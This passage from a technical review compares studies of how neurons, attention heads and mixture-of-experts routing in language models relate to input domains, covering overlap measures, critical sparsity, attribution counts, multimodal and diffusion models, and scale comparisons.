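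| Study | Models | Unit | Selection | Same domain or task | Different ones | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 6 MoE, 7–35B | Neurons in experts | Top 6.25% per layer, 64 documents pooled | 58–74% | 15–24% | 6% |
| Han and colleagues | 6 dense, 24–123B | Neurons | Top 0.1% by attribution, examples pooled | 23% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Li and Subramani | 5 dense, 2–4B | Neurons | Top 10% by attribution, single inputs | 10–51% | Near 0 | 10% (same), 1% or less (different) |
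| Li and Subramani | 5 dense, 2–4B | Heads and MLP blocks | Top 10% by attribution, single inputs | 71–90% | 72% | About 10% |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | 3 MoE, 7–30B | Experts | Top 6 or 8 by average weight, last token | – | 93% | 6–13% |
| Kabakibo and colleagues | 1 dense, 3B | Neurons | Top 40% by activation | 59–70% | 24–26% or 68–72% | 25% or 40% |

The ranges for Li and Subramani are limits derived from their reuse figures, since reuse and pairwise overlap both depend on how often each component occurs. For heads and blocks, components that occur in every input make up 38.5% of an average set, those in at least 85% of inputs make up 60.8%, and those in at least half make up 88.6%. Two inputs must therefore share between 71% and 90% of their components. These limits are approximate because the 88.6% figure is a median and the other two are means. The limits for neurons are much wider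 because neuron reuse is so low.

Several rows remain hard to compare. Li and Subramani's figures for different tasks describe consensus sets, not single inputs, and the 72% figure assumes that these sets are equal in size. Wang, Xu and colleagues report no figure for two samples from the same domain, and Kabakibo and colleagues give no formula for overlap.

Only the first two rows use the same kind of set within and across domains, but their tests differ. Zhou and colleagues compare two samples from the same datasets, while Han and colleagues compare different tasks, such as arithmetic and code. The second test is harder, so a lower overlap does not show that dense models have weaker coupling.

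In Han and colleagues' dense models, the Jaccard index at a selection rate of 5% was 1.4 times as high within domains as across them. In Zhou and colleagues' MoE models, the ratio at a rate of 6.25% was 4.4 to 5.6. This could mean that MoE models separate domains more clearly, but the two studies also differ in their selection rates, their tasks and how they score neurons. Running the same procedure on a dense and an MoE model trained on the same data would isolate the effect of architecture.

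### Do larger models use a smaller part of themselves?

Gated models have almost no activations that are exactly zero, so Szatkowski and colleagues set the small ones to zero. For each token, they rank the entries of an activation vector by absolute value and keep the fewest entries whose absolute values add up to at least a proportion $p$ of the total. If the activations are 6, −2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and $p$ is 0.8, they keep the first two and set the other three to zero, which is a sparsity of 60%. They try many values of $p$. The highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy is its *critical sparsity*.

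For MLP neurons, critical sparsity rose from 50% in Gemma 3 1B to 74% in Gemma 3 27B, and from 44% in Llama 3.2 1B to 52% in Llama 3.1 8B. The trend was less regular in Qwen2.5, with 47% at 0.5 billion parameters, 71% at 3 billion, 61% at 7 billion and 66% at 32 billion. Part of the increase may come from the tests, because models tended to tolerate more sparsity on tasks where they were more accurate, and larger models are more accurate on most tasks.

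At critical sparsity, Gemma 3 27B uses a smaller share of its MLP neurons per token than the 1B model but a larger number, about 345,000 compared with about 89,000. The 27B model has 7.4 times as many MLP neurons in total.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports far smaller numbers. The study covers eighteen models: six that Oskin trained, which differ only in their MLP neurons, and twelve from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Oskin calculates how much each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention head adds to the logit of the predicted token, then counts how many of these components it takes to reach 90% of the total.

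The number of components needed to reach 90% of the total depends on how one treats negative contributions. Suppose three components contribute 5, 4 and 1, another hundred contribute 0.3 each, and a hundred more contribute −0.3 each. The small contributions cancel, so the net total is 10 and the two largest components reach 90% of it. If one ignores the signs, the total is 70, and reaching 90% takes 180 components. The difference is greater in real models, and Oskin argues that the net total is the right one.

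Oskin also runs two ablation tests. A *required* set is the smallest group of top-ranked components whose removal changes the predicted token. A *sufficient* set still produces the same token when Oskin zeroes all other components at that position, while the rest of the text runs normally. Three Qwen2.5 models appear in both studies:

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons used at critical sparsity | 62,000 | 124,000 | 207,000 |
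| Components for 90% of the total, ignoring signs | 55,140 | 115,729 | 210,394 |
| Components for 90% of the net total | 71 | 132 | 191 |
| Required set | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Sufficient set | 4 | 3 | 2 |

(The first row multiplies each model's number of MLP neurons by the share that remains active. The others are medians over predictions.)

The two studies are compatible. The first two rows are surprisingly close, partly by luck, since the cutoffs differ and only Oskin includes attention. Both count nearly every component of noticeable size, including components that cancel each other. The third row counts what remains after cancellation, and this count also grows more slowly than the model. From the smallest to the largest of these models, the number of components rises 4.6-fold, but the number that make up 90% of the net total rises only 2.7-fold. Only the required and sufficient sets show no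 growth with model size.

The tiny sufficient sets call for some caution because the search for them uses the known answer and often fails. In Qwen2.5 7B, it found a set for 32 of 60 predictions. If harder predictions need larger sets and the search fails on them more often, the median size of two describes only the easier predictions. Oskin also included only predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 30%. Sufficient sets are also not unique. When Oskin started the search from a different place in one of the smaller models, the two resulting sets had nothing in common for a fifth of the predictions.

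### More sparsity is not more coupling

The rise in critical sparsity with model size is not evidence that larger models separate domains more, because critical sparsity measures how many neurons a model needs, not which ones. A model that used the same 10% of its neurons for every text would be very sparse but have no coupling between the input domain and the neurons used.

Oskin identified the components in each set but did not sort predictions by domain. In GPT-2, 72% of the components in the sets that account for 90% of the net total occurred in only one prediction. For random sets of the same size, equally concentrated in the last layers, the figure would be about 86%. Some components therefore recur more often than expected by chance, but it is unknown whether they recur within domains.

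Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, measured concentration and separation in the same models. They recorded expert choices while five MoE models answered questions from nine datasets, covering mathematics, science, medicine, law, finance, code and general knowledge. *Routing specialization* measures how far expert use within one dataset departs from even use. *Domain isolation* is one minus the average cosine similarity between a dataset's expert profile and those of the other eight. Averaged over the datasets, the results are:

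| Model | Routing specialization | Domain isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Across model families, more concentrated routing goes together with greater separation between domains. This is partly automatic, because domains that all used every expert almost evenly would have similar routing profiles. Strong concentration lets domains use different experts, but they can also concentrate on the same ones. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B concentrates its routing on fewer experts than the instruction-tuned version, yet its domains are less separate.

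The two Qwen3 reasoning models, a rare comparison by size, have practically equal isolation, although one has almost eight times as many parameters as the other. The difference between the two versions of the 30-billion-parameter model is larger, so training after the first phase may matter more than size. However, each model routed its own answers, so the texts differed. There is also no comparison between two samples of one domain. The two medical datasets have nearly identical scores in every model, which suggests that they resemble each other and lower each other's isolation.

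### The number of experts and the use of shared ones

Many small experts do not always separate domains better than a few large ones. Mixtral, with 8 experts per layer, has a flat domain profile, while OLMoE, with 64, has clear preferences. But DeepSeek-R1, which selects from 256 experts, has lower domain isolation than Qwen3, which has 128. Wang, Xu and colleagues found the same average overlap between domains in models with 64 and 128 experts.

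Expert size also affects measured overlap. If medicine and law used different halves of one large expert, splitting it into those halves would reduce the overlap in expert choices from complete to none, although the model would compute the same thing. Neurons are therefore a fairer unit for comparing models with different numbers of experts. The gap between within-domain and cross-domain overlap, measured in neurons, was similar in all six of Zhou and colleagues' models.

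Shared experts are supposed to handle common knowledge and leave the routed experts free to specialise. The evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts per layer, but its routed experts overlap between domains as much as those of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have no shared experts. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 also have a shared expert, and their domain isolation is lower than Qwen3's. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparisons don't show that shared experts reduce specialisation either.

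Router recordings omit shared experts, which makes pathways look more separate than they are. If two domains had 10% of their six routed experts in common, counting two shared experts as well would raise the overlap to about 33%.

Individual experts also contain inactive neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B tolerate about as much sparsity as dense models. Critical sparsity varied considerably from task to task in dense models, but the average across Qwen3's experts hardly changed. The tasks could still rely on different neurons, since this average reflects only how many neurons are used.

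The activation function matters in both dense and MoE models. Oskin found that in two gated models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 47% to 48% of the components that carry a prediction have negative activations. In GPT-2, which has no gates, none do. A selection rule that keeps only positive activations would therefore miss almost half of the relevant components in the gated models but none in GPT-2.

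### Images and text

Images differ from text far more than medical text differs from legal text. Multimodal MoE models process images and text in the same expert layers, so they are a good place to look for a strong link between input domain and internal pathway. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave three such models equal numbers of image patches and text tokens.

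In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the experts formed two groups. One received almost only image patches, with text making up 0% to 5% of each expert's activations. In the other, the distribution of text shares peaked at 60% to 65%. This second group is less specialised than the first, because an expert with 60% text still gets 40% of its activations from images. Its average text share must also be above half, since the first group receives almost no text. Gemma 4 26B-A4B showed a similar split, but the distribution in Kimi-VL-A3B was closer to a single peak. Modality also had more influence than domain on how sharply the router favoured some experts over others.

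Marsili and colleagues examined the nearest neighbours of each hidden state within each modality. The neighbours of an image patch were more likely to share its dataset than its colour or position, while the neighbours of a text token were more likely to share its part of speech than its dataset. The text result agrees with the finding that routing in text-only models often follows vocabulary. But image datasets can also differ in resolution and texture, so the image clusters may not reflect subject matter such as medicine or mathematics.

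A test within a single collection of images avoids this problem. Marsili and colleagues took 200 classes of objects and identified the experts that most images in each class activated. Classes with related meanings tended to share more experts. The correlation between distance in meaning and overlap was −0.38, so distance in meaning accounts for about 14% of the variation in overlap. Related objects also tend to look alike, although some pairs that shared many experts, such as jellyfish and sea slugs, look quite different.

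An expert's domain can also be estimated from its router weights alone, by converting the weights into words. In one layer of Qwen3-VL, this method labelled 23 experts as medical, 44 as mathematical and 34 as related to satellite and aerial images. Each group was mostly more active on its own domain, although the match was weaker for mathematical text. The labels add up to 101 in a layer of 128 experts, so either some experts have more than one label or only 27 are left for all other domains. The labels therefore probably describe preferences rather than exclusive roles.

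*MoEMB* (2026) similarly reports that the choice of experts depends far more on the type of input than on the task, in a model that converts images, video and text into vectors for search. Each token uses 8 of 256 experts. Photos and videos share many experts, while document pages and text are each routed differently. These differences are largest in the early layers and mostly fade later, as all types of input converge on a small set of experts. A study that recorded only late layers could therefore miss most of the separation. The data are limited, with 16 samples in each of ten categories, and some types of input may occur mainly with certain tasks.

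### Diffusion language models

Szatkowski and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model with the same architecture as Llama 3 8B. A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. It processes the complete sequence at each step.

LLaDA's average critical sparsity for MLP neurons was 68%, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1 8B. However, the averages come from different sets of tasks, and LLaDA's advantage was slight on the three tasks that the researchers compared directly. They suggest that a model trained to remove noise may be more robust to the errors that sparsity introduces.

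The researchers also compared which neurons were active at each step while the model wrote code. The amount of sparsity stayed roughly constant, but the active neurons changed. Overlap with the first step fell quickly. Except in the earliest layers, even successive steps overlapped too little for the researchers to recommend reusing one step's selection in the next.

In diffusion models, one answer may use a different set of neurons at each step, which complicates the idea of a pathway. A comparison of mathematics and medicine would have to look at texts at the same step or combine all the steps. Otherwise, two texts could seem to use different neurons only because one was closer to completion. Szatkowski and colleagues compared steps within one kind of task, so the link between domain and pathway remains untested in diffusion models.

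### The missing comparison

Measuring how coupling changes with size would require several models from one family, trained on the same data and compared on the same domains in the same units. The two Qwen3 reasoning models come close, but they cover only two sizes, and the only measure available for them is of expert use. Han and colleagues studied a wider range of dense models, six in all, but these differ in more than size. The ranking of task pairs by neuron overlap was similar across the six, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, so the pattern is not peculiar to one model.

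The Pythia models would suit such a study because their developers trained many sizes on the same data in the same order. Oskin left them out because their attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, while the method assumes that the MLP block receives the output of the attention block in the same layer. Measures based on activations alone would not have this problem.

Even with ideal models, selecting a fixed percentage of neurons could make comparisons across model sizes misleading. In the example of a pool of 1,000 neurons in a layer of 10,000, selecting the top 10% in two averaged samples gives nearly identical sets. If a larger model had the same pool in a layer of 100,000, the top 10% would include 9,000 other neurons. If noise determined which others were selected, the two sets would share only about 18% of their members, and coupling would appear to fall sharply with model size.

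*MoE Routing Testbed* includes one check of whether the causes of coupling carry over to larger models. After small experiments on load balancing, it trained models 35 times larger, with 9.6 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, balancing expert use over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. All versions used their experts about equally evenly, but it reports better predictions when balancing covered more sequences, especially on specialised text such as scientific papers and mathematics. The benefit therefore persists at this size, but it supports a stronger link between domains and experts only indirectly, because the check measured prediction error and not overlap.

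The largest models in these comparisons are DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and a dense model with 123 billion. The comparisons do not include Kimi K3, which is about four times as large as DeepSeek-R1, or the closed GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Outside researchers could repeat the measurements on Kimi K3 if they had enough hardware, but only the developers of the closed models can access their activations.
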